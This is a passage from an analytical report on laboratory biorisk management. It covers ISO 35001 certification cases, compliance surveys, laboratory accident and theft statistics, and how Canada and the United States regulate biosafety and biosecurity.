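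Bureau Veritas, a certification company, audited the laboratory by video call over three days in the spring of 2022, for six or seven hours a day. On the first day, the auditors checked the documents, discussed the site and its readiness with staff, and confirmed that the laboratory had completed a cycle of internal audits. They found a few non-conformities in the documents, which the laboratory had to correct before the final stage. On the other two days, they reviewed legal and contractual duties, performance indicators, management's responsibilities and the corrections. They concluded that the system met the standard, and the laboratory passed its first annual audit in 2023.

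A video call is a reasonable way to read a procedure or interview a technician, but a poor way to inspect a building, because the auditors see only what the camera shows and can't try a door. The consultant had recommended that a specialist company revalidate the building's systems, which nobody had done since the building opened. Danelyan and Tumanyan do not list revalidation among the completed work.

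Danelyan and Tumanyan also state that the laboratory did not meet the requirements for an employee health programme and vaccination, because Armenia had not yet passed the necessary regulations. They do not explain why Bureau Veritas granted the certificate anyway. Certifiers can generally accept a minor non-conformity if the client has a credible plan to correct it, but a laboratory cannot change national law. The certificate was therefore not proof that the staff had medical monitoring and vaccines.

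The laboratory still had other work to do, including getting all staff to use one method of risk assessment and writing down clear duties for the advisor and the committee. The case is good evidence that a laboratory with modern equipment and foreign support can build the system in about a year, but weak evidence about safety, because Danelyan and Tumanyan give no figures for accidents or losses before and after the system was built.

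### How many laboratories have a certificate

Nobody appears to publish a count of ISO 35001 certificates. ISO's yearly survey of certificates for its management standards does not include it. The survey covered 12 standards in 2020, according to *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the global association of accreditation bodies. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16. The survey includes even standards with very few certificates. In 2024, ISO 29001, a quality standard for the oil and gas industry, had 26, compared with 1,474,118 for ISO 9001, the quality standard.

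Even standards included in the survey may be undercounted. According to ISO's notes, the 2022 survey counted only certificates from accredited certifiers. The 2024 figures come from IAF CertSearch, the International Accreditation Forum's global database, which depends on certifiers to submit their data. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certifiers to do so and warns that submitting data voluntarily may break accreditation law (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*).

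The available estimates of uptake are impressions. Morris wrote in 2024 that few biocontainment laboratories worldwide had sought certification, and none in New Zealand. In September 2026, Garbuglia and colleagues still described the use of ISO 35001 as limited. They cite a count of 3,515 biosafety level 3 laboratories in 149 countries, so even a hundred certificates would cover only a small share of them.

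Morris also reported, citing a personal communication, that Indonesia was the only country with ISO 35001 on its list of certifiable standards. MUTU International, a certification company there, advertises audits against the national version of the standard. But the Armenian certificate was already two years old when Morris wrote. Morris could still be right if Bureau Veritas had no accreditation for ISO 35001, which Danelyan and Tumanyan do not discuss.

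National adoption is easier to trace. Singapore adopted ISO 35001 unchanged as a national standard in 2021, and the current Singapore edition includes ISO's 2024 climate amendment. Indonesia's standards body, BSN, drafted an identical national version of the amendment, *Sistem manajemen biorisiko laboratorium dan organisasi terkait lainnya* (2024). Adoption makes the text available as a national document, but does not by itself require any laboratory to follow it or show how many do.

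Training is another indirect sign of interest. In July 2025, an EU-funded project brought 22 biosafety officers, laboratory managers and regulators from ten countries in East and Central Africa to a workshop in Dar es Salaam. *Raising the standard* (EU Global Threats programme, 2025) describes how participants assessed the risks of laboratory tasks, carried them out, and then used checklists and detection chemicals to check how well they had decontaminated. This goes further than an audit of documents, because a chemical that still shows up on a bench is direct evidence that the cleaning failed.

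The organisers described ISO 35001 as having over 200 criteria. This fits the 202-item checklist from the Indonesian study, while the Armenian consultant's 54 scores covered whole subsections. Joris Sprokholt, an expert on the project, wanted laboratories to divide the work, with one writing a biosafety policy and another a calibration procedure, and then exchange templates. This would save a lot of effort, but a laboratory could copy another's policy without assessing its own work and end up with good documents that do not describe what its staff do.

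### Why few laboratories seek a certificate

According to Garbuglia and colleagues, laboratories in several European countries do not yet use ISO 35001 widely, and some of these countries have no accredited body to carry out the audit. A laboratory there could hire a foreign certifier, but its own authorities might give the result little weight. Morris expected this problem in New Zealand. The shortage probably sustains itself, because certifiers without clients have little reason to train auditors in pathogen safety and security, and laboratories cannot become clients until someone offers the service. Belgium argued in 2011 that a worldwide standard would make certification profitable, but in much of Europe this has not happened.

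The more important reason may be that laboratories can legally operate without the certificate. Garbuglia and colleagues found that national authorities generally do not require one for a licence. Laboratories must still satisfy national rules. In New Zealand, for example, the Ministry for Primary Industries regularly inspects biocontainment laboratories and audits them against its own facility standards. A laboratory that added ISO 35001 certification would pay for another audit and still have to undergo the ministry's.

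Certification also costs money. Morris cites a review of laboratory accidents that names two obstacles: the investment needed to bring a laboratory's infrastructure up to the standard, and the need for strong commitment from its leaders. The Armenian laboratory's management hesitated at first over the continuing cost of supplies and regular audits. Some staff feared extra work, but changed their minds when they realised they were already doing most of it and mainly had to organise and document it better. Danelyan and Tumanyan acknowledge that they relied on international funding and training, and that the project would have taken longer without the earlier improvements to their building. They give no total cost. A laboratory without a foreign sponsor would itself have to pay for the consultant, the courses and the certifier.

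Even reading the standard costs money. One catalogue in the Gulf region sells the 26-page text for 164.65 US dollars, and the 2026 guide is a separate purchase. This is a minor expense for a large hospital but may matter to a village clinic, which has to pay before it can find out whether the standard suits it. CEN's older agreement is free to read. In the United States, CDC's *Access to ISO 35001:2019 Biorisk Management for Laboratories and Other Related Organisations* (2024) offers the text free to laboratories that appoint a contact person.

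Laboratories may now also have a reason to delay certification, because ABSA International expects the new edition by November 2028. A laboratory that starts this year could obtain its certificate in 2027 and have to revise its system soon afterwards.

### Using the standard without a certificate

A laboratory can follow ISO 35001, and benefit from it, without being certified. Morris reports that some Australian laboratories already do this, either by choosing particular clauses or by adopting the whole standard informally. *Piloting the ISO 35001:2019 Standard* (Chester and Marsico, 2023) describes a joint pilot that the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) and CDC began with two US public health laboratories, including New Hampshire's. CDC later used the pilot's results in a training session for other laboratories that also covered the first steps of implementation and how to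 set biorisk management objectives (CDC, 2024). APHL recommends the standard because it gives laboratories a structured way to find and reduce risks and helps them comply with regulations and build a safety culture.

King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* makes the fullest case for wider adoption. It recommends ISO 35001 to all laboratories that do high-consequence work with pathogens. Because the standard does not prescribe specific locks or filters, laboratories can use it alongside whatever their national law requires. Where the law has few requirements, the standard offers a guide to good practice. Laboratories can also use it now, without waiting for governments to negotiate a new text. A laboratory that follows the standard creates records that a national regulator or another outside body can audit. An official who already visits a hospital could therefore examine its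 inventory checks and management reviews, and the hospital would not need a commercial certifier.

A laboratory can say it follows ISO 35001 when it has adopted only the easy parts. Judging by the Indonesian and Armenian laboratories, it would most likely drop internal audit and management review, and without them nobody would notice that the rest had lapsed. The prospect of an outside audit helps prevent this. The Armenian laboratory had good locks for years but carried out its first biorisk assessment only while preparing for the certifier's visit.

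Laboratories could get some of the same pressure from their peers. King's College London recommends that high-consequence laboratories review one another's practices. Visitors from a similar laboratory would know where people tend to cut corners, perhaps better than a general auditor would. They might also hold back criticism, particularly if the laboratory they are visiting will later review theirs. Someone would also have to decide how much of the security assessment the visitors may see.

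Garbuglia and colleagues want an independent international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with experts who could examine buildings, laboratory work and maintenance budgets. Its inspections would fill the gap that certificates leave on physical structures. But the nuclear agency can inspect sites because governments have agreed to this by treaty, and no comparable agreement covers pathogen laboratories in general. A King's College London report describes a single powerful international body as appealing but a long-term project with an uncertain outcome. Morris mentions a more modest proposal from the same report, under which an existing group of national biosafety and biosecurity regulators would act as international auditor for ISO 35001.

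Adopting the standard is probably worthwhile for the hospital whether or not it seeks certification. It could start with the risk assessment and the internal audit, invite a biosafety officer from another hospital to take part, and report the results to its management once a year. Certification makes more sense for a laboratory that has to convince outsiders, such as foreign partners or funders, and that has a certifier they trust.

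## What surveys and case studies show about results

The advice to adopt ISO 35001 assumes that it makes laboratories safer and more secure. Testing this would require finding out whether laboratories follow the standards, whether managing safety and security in one system changes how safety and security staff work, and whether accidents and thefts become rarer. Surveys give a reasonable picture of compliance but almost no information on how the two groups work together. Accident data exist but are hard to interpret, and there are hardly any known thefts.

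### Four surveys of compliance

*Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* covers 25 laboratories at level 3 and seven at level 4. Their biosafety officers filled in a checklist that laboratories in a European network had agreed on. It covers 14 subjects, from ventilation to biosecurity, and overlaps a great deal with CWA 15793, though it is not a copy.

The 32 laboratories did best on everyday bench work, where 29 met every item on handling infectious material and 25 met every item on standard microbiological practice. They did worse on things needed only occasionally. Besides the weak results on emergency planning, only 12 had complete maintenance and calibration records, and 19 lacked measures or national rules for closing a laboratory. In 22, emergency training did not involve outside responders such as the fire brigade. Five had no override for opening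 the emergency exit doors, the fault that would matter most in the hospital's fire.

The published text also lists the containment perimeter among the weakest subjects, with 11 laboratories fully compliant. But the accompanying table gives 29, which matches the scores for individual laboratories.

Counting only full compliance makes the laboratories look worse than they were. The emergency section had up to 30 items, and a laboratory that missed one counted as falling short. On average, the 32 laboratories met about 91% of the emergency items. However, nobody checked the officers' answers on site, and the laboratories were probably better run than most because national authorities had nominated them for the network.

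*Analysis of Bio-Risk Management System Implementation in Indonesian Higher Education Laboratory* measured compliance with ISO 35001 at 11 university laboratories. Researchers scored each laboratory on 202 items, giving one point where documents proved full implementation and half a point for partial implementation. Two laboratories scored 58% and 55%, and the others scored between 33% and 44%. ISO sets no pass mark, so the researchers followed earlier work in taking 50% as the mark of a good result, though a certifier would expect far more. Nine of the 11 laboratories scored zero on policy because the university had a general health and safety policy but none on biorisk.

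Some of the detailed scores are doubtful. Most of the laboratories received seven points out of eight for emergency planning, although according to the article none had an emergency programme for biological risks. The table gives five laboratories full marks for internal audit, but according to the text almost none had carried one out. The audit scores are identical to those for corrective action, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

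Lestari, Kadir and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of Bio-Risk Management System*, used the same 202 items at the national referral centre of a private Indonesian laboratory chain. Its eight laboratories averaged 84%. They share a building and management, and their scores differed only on the planning and control of operations, so the result describes one organisation. The centre already held certificates for quality management and occupational safety, which require many of the same procedures for documents, audits and corrections. This probably explains part of its lead over the university, though money may explain as much.

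The centre had not appointed a biorisk management advisor, who has the power to stop work. Because each of the 202 items counts equally, a laboratory can still score 84% without one.

Both Indonesian studies took place in May and June 2020, about six months after ISO published ISO 35001. They show how much of the standard these laboratories already met, but provide little evidence about what happens when a laboratory adopts it.

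The fourth survey, *A Cross-Sectional Survey to Assess Biorisk Management System* (Muhammad, Sarwar and colleagues, 2021), covers 30 ordinary diagnostic and research laboratories in north-west Pakistan. The laboratories, a convenience sample, answered an online questionnaire in late 2016. The questions came from CWA 15793 and a WHO assessment tool. Nearly all the laboratories used lab coats (97%) and gloves (93%), but only 40% used goggles, 30% had an immunisation programme and 17% had an eyewash station.

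Muhammad and colleagues also compared the 11 diagnostic laboratories in their sample with a survey from 2012. Results improved on all eight questions common to both surveys. For example, the share of laboratories with containers for needles and other sharp objects rose from 11% to 45%. They attribute the improvement to training that national and international organisations had provided since 2012. This is plausible, but the sample is small (45% is five laboratories), and the laboratories that answered in 2016 may have been more motivated than those surveyed earlier.

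### Safety and security scores compared

Three of the surveys scored safety and security subjects separately, so their results can show whether security lags behind. The table gives the average share of items met. The university's average counts the joint score for three laboratories three times.

| Subject | European laboratories | Indonesian university | Indonesian referral centre |
|---|---|---|---|
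| Emergency planning | 91% | 77% | 88% |
| Protective equipment | 90% | 75% | 100% |
| Physical security | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| Inventory of biological material | 93% | 64% | 100% |

Physical security scored about as well as the safety subjects, and at the university it scored better. The Pakistani laboratories also did relatively well on security, meeting 81% of the items on average, well above their results for goggles or immunisation.

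This result is better than the safety-focused wording of the standards would suggest, but most of the security items were easy to meet. Five of the 54 questions in the Pakistani questionnaire were about security. Four of them covered locks and access, which most buildings with expensive equipment have anyway. The fifth was about whether laboratories check that a request for material comes from a legitimate source, and only 60% did. No question covered the reliability of staff.

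Where surveys did ask about staff, the results were weaker. Only 14 of the 32 European laboratories met every item on personnel suitability and reliability, compared with 22 for physical security. Six did not check criminal records and 12 did not use photo identification. Still, the average laboratory met about 89% of the personnel items, so most gaps were small. Lestari and colleagues also found that the referral centre had not put staff reliability measures in place, which is the more worrying gap for insider theft.

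The comparison probably flatters security, because the European results leave out anything that could reveal a security weakness.

### Whether one system changes how people work

None of the four surveys records whether a laboratory ran safety and security as one programme or two, so they cannot show whether merging them makes a security manager attend the committee more often or a biosafety officer more likely to notice a suspicious request for a sample. The Armenian laboratory built a merged system, but its staff published no comparison with a laboratory that kept safety and security separate.

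The choice of respondents gives a small clue about whether laboratories managed biosafety and biosecurity together. In the European study, biosafety officers signed the whole checklist, including the biosecurity chapter. In Pakistan, the survey was intended for technicians, supervisors, quality managers, students, research officers and university teachers, but not security staff. One person may have been able to answer for both subjects because the laboratory managed them together, or security staff may have had no part in the survey because they had little part in the laboratory's work. These explanations have opposite implications for the merger, and the data fit both.

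Supporters of merging safety and security programmes have relied since 2008 on the claim that a merged system makes people coordinate. Researchers could test this directly by taking 40 laboratories that plan to merge their programmes and 40 similar ones that do not, and following both groups for two years. They could record how often security staff see a new project before it starts, how long a report of a missing tube takes to reach both departments, and whether the emergency and security plans give the same instruction about the doors. These measures would not show that anyone was safer.

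### What the accident data can show

Any claim that the standards prevent accidents needs a count of accidents. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, databases and online reports for *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They found 94 reports describing 309 infected people, eight of whom died. They also counted 16 pathogen escapes from laboratories. The 309 includes only infected people, although Garbuglia and colleagues describe it as a number of incidents that include escapes.

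Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors. This figure matters because a management system is supposed to improve training and written procedures. However, it depends heavily on *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which accounted for 154 of the infections. Of these, 150 were attributed to procedural errors, and 109 came from a single outbreak among US students and laboratory staff. Without this bacterium, procedural errors account for about 64 of the remaining 155 infections, or 41%.

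The category is also very broad. It includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment, sniffing a culture dish and washing hands badly, and covers both suspected and proven errors. A good system should catch many of these failures, but the review did not record which laboratories had a biorisk management system. Its finding that procedures often fail therefore doesn't show whether the standards reduce those failures.

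Counting laboratory infections also misses the scale of the worst events. In 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and the resulting escape of *Brucella* infected 10,528 people, about 34 times the 309 laboratory infections. A standard could halve needle injuries and still have little effect on total harm if it did nothing to prevent a similar escape.

Nobody knows how complete these counts are. According to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, few countries require laboratories to report accidents. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, probably more because its accidents get published than because it has more of them. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, every earlier list of such events is incomplete, partly because the cases come from self-reporting. A later review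 by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. It covers three more years, but even pandemic years seem unlikely to have produced all 403 extra infections. The review's search methods probably account for many of them.

Canada has required laboratories licensed to handle human pathogens to report incidents since the end of 2015. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 361 incidents from 2016 to 2022 in which people came into contact with a pathogen or toxin. These exposed 781 people, of whom 25 had a confirmed or suspected infection. Compulsory reporting therefore captured about 30 other exposed people for every infection that might reach a medical journal, and a review like Blacksell's would miss them.

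Even these figures are hard to compare over time. The number of exposure incidents rose from 42 in 2017 to 93 in 2018, then fell to 39 by 2022. In March 2018, the authorities added questions to the reporting form that gave examples of human factors, such as departing from a procedure or having too little time. The share of causes that laboratories attributed to human factors rose from about 10% in the first years to about 25% later, and Balbontin and colleagues think the new form may explain this.

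Balbontin and colleagues also calculated rates, which peaked at 9.4 exposure incidents per 100 licences in 2018 and fell to 3.7 in 2022. These rates do not account for how much work people do under each licence. In an invented example, one laboratory has four needle injuries a year in 80,000 hours of work, and another has two in 20,000 hours. The first is safer, with five injuries per 100,000 hours against ten, but nobody could tell that from the number of licences.

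Better reporting also makes the results harder to judge. If a laboratory adopts the standard and its staff report more of their mistakes as a result, its recorded accidents will go up. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would conclude that the standard had made things worse. Serious infections are a better measure because they are harder to hide, but they are much rarer.

### Why thefts are almost impossible to count

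Deliberate acts barely appear in the records. In Canada, the only report of a stolen biological agent came in 2019, after a student had threatened to steal one. The authorities found that no theft had taken place and removed the report from the count.

The United States monitors its most dangerous agents more closely. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold them, had 230 registered organisations in 2024 and received nine reports of losses and none of theft. One organisation found its missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors. The 2019 figures, which the campaign group Judicial Watch obtained from a report to Congress, were similar, with 13 reported losses and no thefts.

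These zeros are reassuring, but they cover only thefts that someone noticed. In 2014, staff moving a laboratory on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in cold storage, in boxes of material dating from 1946 to 1964. If someone had taken a vial before the move, no inventory would have shown it. Blacksell and colleagues list the discovery as an accidental escape caused by a procedural error, though it was just as much a security failure.

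Other security figures are also hard to interpret. In 2024, the US programme denied 18 people access to the agents and passed 14 security matters to the FBI. Some of those people may have been dangerous, but the figures measure how much screening took place, not how many thefts it prevented.

Suppose that every theft did come to light, and that someone wanted to test whether a biorisk management system halves their number. With two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of thefts the study would need:

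thefts needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.5)² ≈ 65

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and ln 0.5 is the natural logarithm of 0.5, which represents the halving. If, for illustration, one laboratory in 1,000 suffered a theft each year without the system and one in 2,000 with it, researchers would have to observe each group for about 43,000 laboratory-years to record 65 thefts in total. If all of the world's roughly 3,500 level 3 laboratories took part and half adopted the system, the study would take about 25 years.

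The same calculation for accidents gives a much more manageable study size. If a system halved exposure incidents from four a year per 100 licences, close to the recent Canadian rate, to two, the study would need about 1,100 licence-years in each group. Canada has about 1,000 licences, so a study that split them evenly could finish in a little over two years. But there is no large group of laboratories that have adopted the standard, and no record of which ones have.

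### Evidence from occupational safety certificates

Nobody has measured the effect of ISO 35001 on accidents. The closest evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, an occupational safety standard that supplied many of the definitions in CEN's CWA 15793. Its effect is easier to study because thousands of ordinary workplaces hold certificates and many countries collect injury statistics.

A certificate alone is weak evidence of good safety results. OHSAS 18001 does not require any particular level of safety performance, as a speaker explains in *The Future in Focus*, a presentation from the certification company LRQA. A factory with many injuries can therefore hold a certificate if its procedures are in order. Even if certified factories have fewer injuries, this might only be a selection effect, in which factories that were already safe found it easier to apply.

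Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and they used two methods to separate this selection effect from the effect of certification.

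With propensity score matching, researchers use a workplace's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to seek certification, then compare each certified workplace with uncertified ones that were about equally likely to do so. With difference-in-differences, they compare how each group changed over time instead of comparing final results. Suppose a certified factory goes from 10 injuries a year to 6.4, while its matched counterpart goes from 10 to 8 because the whole industry is improving. The certified factory would probably have had 8 injuries without certification, so the estimated effect of certification is the fall from 8 to 6.4, or 20%.

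Viswanathan and colleagues found a 20% reduction in all injuries and illnesses, the same figure as in this invented example, and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. The research covered roughly 300 certified establishments, according to *Prioritizing people*, a report from BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification.

These methods remove a lot of the selection effect, but they can only match workplaces on things the researchers can observe. If a new factory manager buys better machines and applies for a certificate in the same year, the estimated effect of the certificate will include some of the effect of the machines.

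*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), a Danish study that followed 13,102 workplaces, reached a less favourable result. The risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification and did not fall further afterwards. The simplest explanation is that safer firms sought certification and gained nothing measurable from it.

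Preparation could also explain part of the result. The Armenian laboratory made most of its changes before it had a certificate. If Danish firms did the same, some of the standard's benefit would appear before certification and look like selection. Two years is a long time to prepare, though, so this probably does not explain the whole 14%. The two studies also measured different things. Severe accidents are hard to conceal, while the US total includes minor cases, which a firm proud of its certificate might be slower to record.

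Together, the studies make a modest reduction in ordinary laboratory injuries plausible. A hospital that trains its staff, records needle injuries and corrects the causes is doing much the same as a certified factory. The estimate is less useful for infections, which depend on the microbe and the containment equipment as well as on working habits, and it is almost no help in predicting an event like the one in Lanzhou.

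### Why the result does not carry over to theft

The US study worked because injuries are common. Researchers could look at each workplace's injury record before certification, match it with a similar workplace and compare how the two records changed. If a laboratory had no known thefts before certification and none afterwards, its record can't show whether certification made a difference. Researchers also can't match laboratories on their history of theft, because nearly all of them have no known thefts.

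An injured worker also has a reason to report the injury, for treatment or compensation, whereas a theft can go unnoticed. Better record-keeping might therefore reveal more thefts and make a more secure laboratory look less secure.

Thieves can also change their route in response to a control, so even a proven 20% reduction in injuries would give no reason to expect any particular reduction in thefts.

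Security managers can still measure whether their controls work when someone tests them. A hospital could ask a trusted member of staff to remove a harmless dummy tube from the tularaemia freezer and record how long it takes anyone to notice. If 60% of laboratories without a merged system detected the removal within a month, compared with 80% of those with one, about 80 tests in each group would reliably show the difference. A national programme could realistically run that many, but none of the four surveys included such a test.

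The tests would have limits, because staff who know that dummy tubes exist may count more carefully for a while, and a colleague playing the thief is less inventive than a real thief. But a failed test would be clear evidence of a weakness, and the hospital would find it without losing any bacteria.

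## National rules that merge biosafety and biosecurity or keep them apart

Governments have had to decide, without proof of what works, whether to cover accidents and theft in one set of rules. CEN faced the same choice, but governments can also enforce their rules by refusing licences, inspecting laboratories and prosecuting. Canada covers both subjects in one act. The United States strictly regulates a list of dangerous agents and leaves most other laboratory safety to guidance and grant conditions. Denmark has a separate authority for biosecurity.

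| | Canada | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Most work with human pathogens in risk groups 2 to 4 | Holding agents and toxins on a federal list | Holding listed agents and related materials that could serve as weapons |
| Who inspects | Public Health Agency of Canada, or the Canadian Food Inspection Agency for some animal diseases | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness |
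| One inspectorate for both aims? | Yes | Yes for listed agents, no for the rest | No, another authority covers worker safety |
| Who hears about a missing tube | Minister of Health | CDC or the Department of Agriculture, if the agent is on the list | Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness |

### One licence in Canada

Canada regulates biosafety and biosecurity together under its *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), which took effect in December 2015 and changed substantially in March 2026. The Act's stated purpose is to set up "a safety and security regime". With some exemptions, nobody may knowingly grow, store, transfer or dispose of a human pathogen in risk group 2 or above without a licence from the Minister of Health, who may grant one only if the work poses "no undue risk to the health, safety or security of the public". A laboratory could therefore fail this test because of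 either a faulty safety cabinet or an unlocked freezer.

In Canada, a hospital would need a licence to grow tularaemia bacteria. The *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) limit licences to five years for risk group 2 pathogens, three years for most in risk group 3, which includes tularaemia, and one year for risk group 4. Research applicants must also have a plan for managing both biosafety and biosecurity risks. This is the closest Canadian law comes to requiring a biorisk management system, and applicants do not need an ISO 35001 certificate to get a licence.

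The Act leaves out some material that CEN covers. The *Canadian Biosafety Standard* (2022), which licence holders must follow, explains that a pathogen in a patient's blood or tissue sample counts as in its natural environment, so the Act does not apply until someone grows or concentrates it. The hospital would need a licence for a *Brucella* culture but not for the frozen blood samples it was grown from. CEN wanted both in the inventory, which makes more sense for security because a thief with some training could grow the bacteria from the blood.

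Before the hospital gets its licence, it must name a biological safety officer. The officer arranges training in biosafety and biosecurity, carries out inspections, deals with the Minister and reports uncorrected breaches to the licence holder in writing. They must know microbiology and the relevant law and policies on both biosafety and biosecurity, but do not need a background in security. Nobody may obstruct the officer, who can demand records from anyone doing the licensed work. Unlike CWA 15793, the regulations do not give the officer the power to stop the work.

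Government inspectors may enter a laboratory at any reasonable time, open containers, take samples and examine computer files. They can also order the laboratory to correct a fault at its own expense, and the order remains in force while the Minister reviews it. They treat laboratories differently according to risk. Under the Government of Canada's *Policy on Compliance Monitoring, Verification and Regulatory Risk-Based Activities*, a laboratory that is new to a pathogen may count as a higher risk because it has no record of compliance. This could apply to the hospital's tularaemia project.

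The main advantage of the single act is probably in reporting. A licence holder must inform the Minister without delay of an accidental release, an incident that may have made someone ill, or a pathogen that is stolen or "otherwise missing". A hospital that loses a tube of tularaemia bacteria therefore reports to the Minister whether the tube was stolen or mislaid, and must also take reasonable steps to find it.

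Since March 2026, Canadian laboratories have had to report an incident when they have reasonable grounds to "suspect" that it has happened, rather than to "believe" that it has. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026) describes the change as a way to improve reporting. The change will probably also cause a jump in Canadian incident figures after 2026.

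The Act also offers some reassurance to a technician who is afraid to admit a mistake. Prosecutors cannot use a report against the person who made it in a criminal case, unless the report was knowingly false or the person showed "wanton or reckless disregard" for others. This protection does not cover the technician's job or access to the laboratory. If the hospital bars someone who holds a government security clearance, it must give the Minister its reasons, and the Minister may suspend the clearance.

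Canadian law punishes deliberate acts more severely than carelessness. Someone who puts the public at risk by failing to take reasonable precautions faces up to five years in prison, or ten if the failure was reckless. Someone who intentionally releases a pathogen and causes a death can go to prison for life.

### Separate security rules under the Canadian licence

Canada requires a separate biosecurity risk assessment. Laboratories at containment level 2 and above must complete it alongside a broad assessment covering both biosafety and biosecurity and local assessments of particular activities. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Biosafety Guideline* on biosecurity risk assessment gives it its own method. Sandia National Laboratories recommends much the same arrangement.

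The biosecurity plan is part of the laboratory's biosafety manual, which is part of its biosafety programme. The laboratory can keep sensitive parts separate so that only authorised staff see them. But a safety officer who is responsible for the manual will probably write the security plan too, unless the hospital follows the government's suggestion to involve security practitioners and cybersecurity specialists.

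Security clearances apply to a smaller group of agents, mainly the pathogens in risk groups 3 and 4 on a list kept by the Australia Group, an informal association of countries that coordinates export controls. Tularaemia bacteria are on the list. The Minister checks each applicant's criminal record, police intelligence and credit history, and obtains an assessment from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. Someone without a clearance can enter only if supervised by a person who has one, and that person can supervise only one visitor at a time. The government does this screening itself, whereas CEN left background checks to the employer.

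Most Canadian laboratories don't need security clearances for their staff. In March 2019, according to the Government of Canada, 916 of 986 licences were for risk group 2, so at most 70, or about 7%, could have involved agents that require clearances. At that time, 439 people held one. For the other laboratories, the merged system consists mainly of ordinary safety requirements plus a biosecurity plan.

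The licensing system also divides pathogens by the species they infect. The Public Health Agency deals with human pathogens, while the Canadian Food Inspection Agency deals with imports of animal pathogens not found in Canada. A veterinary laboratory could therefore answer to both agencies, each of which covers both safety and security.

### How security fared under the merged regulator

The regulator's own review, the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Biosecurity Program 2019-2020 to 2024-2025* (2026), found that the rules had focused mainly on biosafety and containment, with limited requirements for biosecurity. About ten years after the Act took effect, the agency still needed to "build a biosecurity oversight function". People with biosecurity expertise were scarce in the agency, in the rest of the government and in research institutions.

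The evaluation also raises doubts about how far one inspector covers both aims. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Inspection Summaries 2024-2025* (2026) refers to "biosafety and biosecurity inspections", while the evaluation refers to "biosafety and biocontainment inspections" and, separately, to evaluations of biosecurity plans. It advises the agency to settle on a feasible number of these plan evaluations. The inspectors have legal authority over both subjects, but the agency seems to have checked security partly by reading plans, and had not worked out how many it could read.

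The evaluators report that 99% of the compliance problems found were minor. This is reassuring about safety but much less so about security, because laboratories cannot be found in breach of security requirements that do not exist. Several passages in the published summary are blacked out, some of them close to the remarks on biosecurity, so the public version may leave out the most serious weaknesses.

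The Canadian experience supports the worry that security becomes subordinate to safety in a merged system, but it doesn't show that the merger was the cause. The evaluators explain that biosecurity seemed less urgent when the rules were written, and that insider activity, cyberattacks and synthetic biology have since made it more pressing. The programme also relied on temporary funding. A separate security agency set up in 2015 might have had even less money, since few people then saw the need for one.

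Canada has responded by keeping its merged system and adding security rules to it. Since 5 January 2026, laboratories licensed for risk group 4 have had to follow the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity Addendum to the Canadian Biosafety Standard, Third Edition*, which covers the surrounding premises as well as the containment area. The agency addresses it to security staff as well as biological safety officers. The hospital's level 3 suite would not have to follow it, but the amended Act applies more widely and requires every licence holder to list the people who can reach the facility remotely by computer. The agency also planned to rewrite the terms of its advisory committee to distinguish biosecurity expertise from biosafety expertise, and to recruit members who know about physical security.

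### Strict rules for a list in the United States

For the agents on its list, the United States combines safety and security about as closely as Canada does. A laboratory that wants to keep tularaemia bacteria must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together. It needs security, biosafety and incident response plans, and the programme's inspectors look at all three. The laboratory reports thefts, losses and releases to the same programme, while the FBI checks the people who will have access.

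The American system treats listed agents differently from all others. A laboratory that grows *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which is not on the list, needs no comparable federal registration. It follows workplace safety law and an advisory biosafety manual published by CDC and the National Institutes of Health. As a condition of any funding from the National Institutes of Health, it must also follow the institutes' rules on genetically modified organisms. These rules and guidance deal mainly with accidents.

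*Salmonella* is a good test of this approach because it has caused both accidental and deliberate harm. Besides the large outbreak among American students and laboratory staff, it was used in a 1984 attack in Oregon. *Novel Dutch Self-Assessment Biosecurity Toolkit to Identify Biorisk Gaps* recounts how members of a religious commune ordered the bacteria from a commercial supplier, grew them in their own laboratory and contaminated ten salad bars, making more than 750 people ill. A list of the most dangerous agents leaves out a common microbe like this one. Canada puts it in risk group 2, and a supplier there now has to take reasonable care to check that the buyer has a licence or is exempt from needing one. A determined buyer could still lie, but the supplier can check the claim.

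The list usefully concentrates inspectors on the 230 or so organisations whose agents could do the most harm in an attack. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of about 1,650 level 3 laboratories in the United States, nearly half the world's total, and there must be far more level 2 laboratories. Licensing all of them would be a huge undertaking, and some scientists already blame the security rules for driving researchers away from listed agents.

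Funding rules are the main controls on research that others could misuse, such as an experiment to make a virus spread more easily. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 federal policy that would have required institutions to screen such work. The policy would have covered only federally funded research, so a privately funded company could have ignored it. An executive order superseded it before it was due to take effect, and at the end of July 2026 the government was still working on a replacement.

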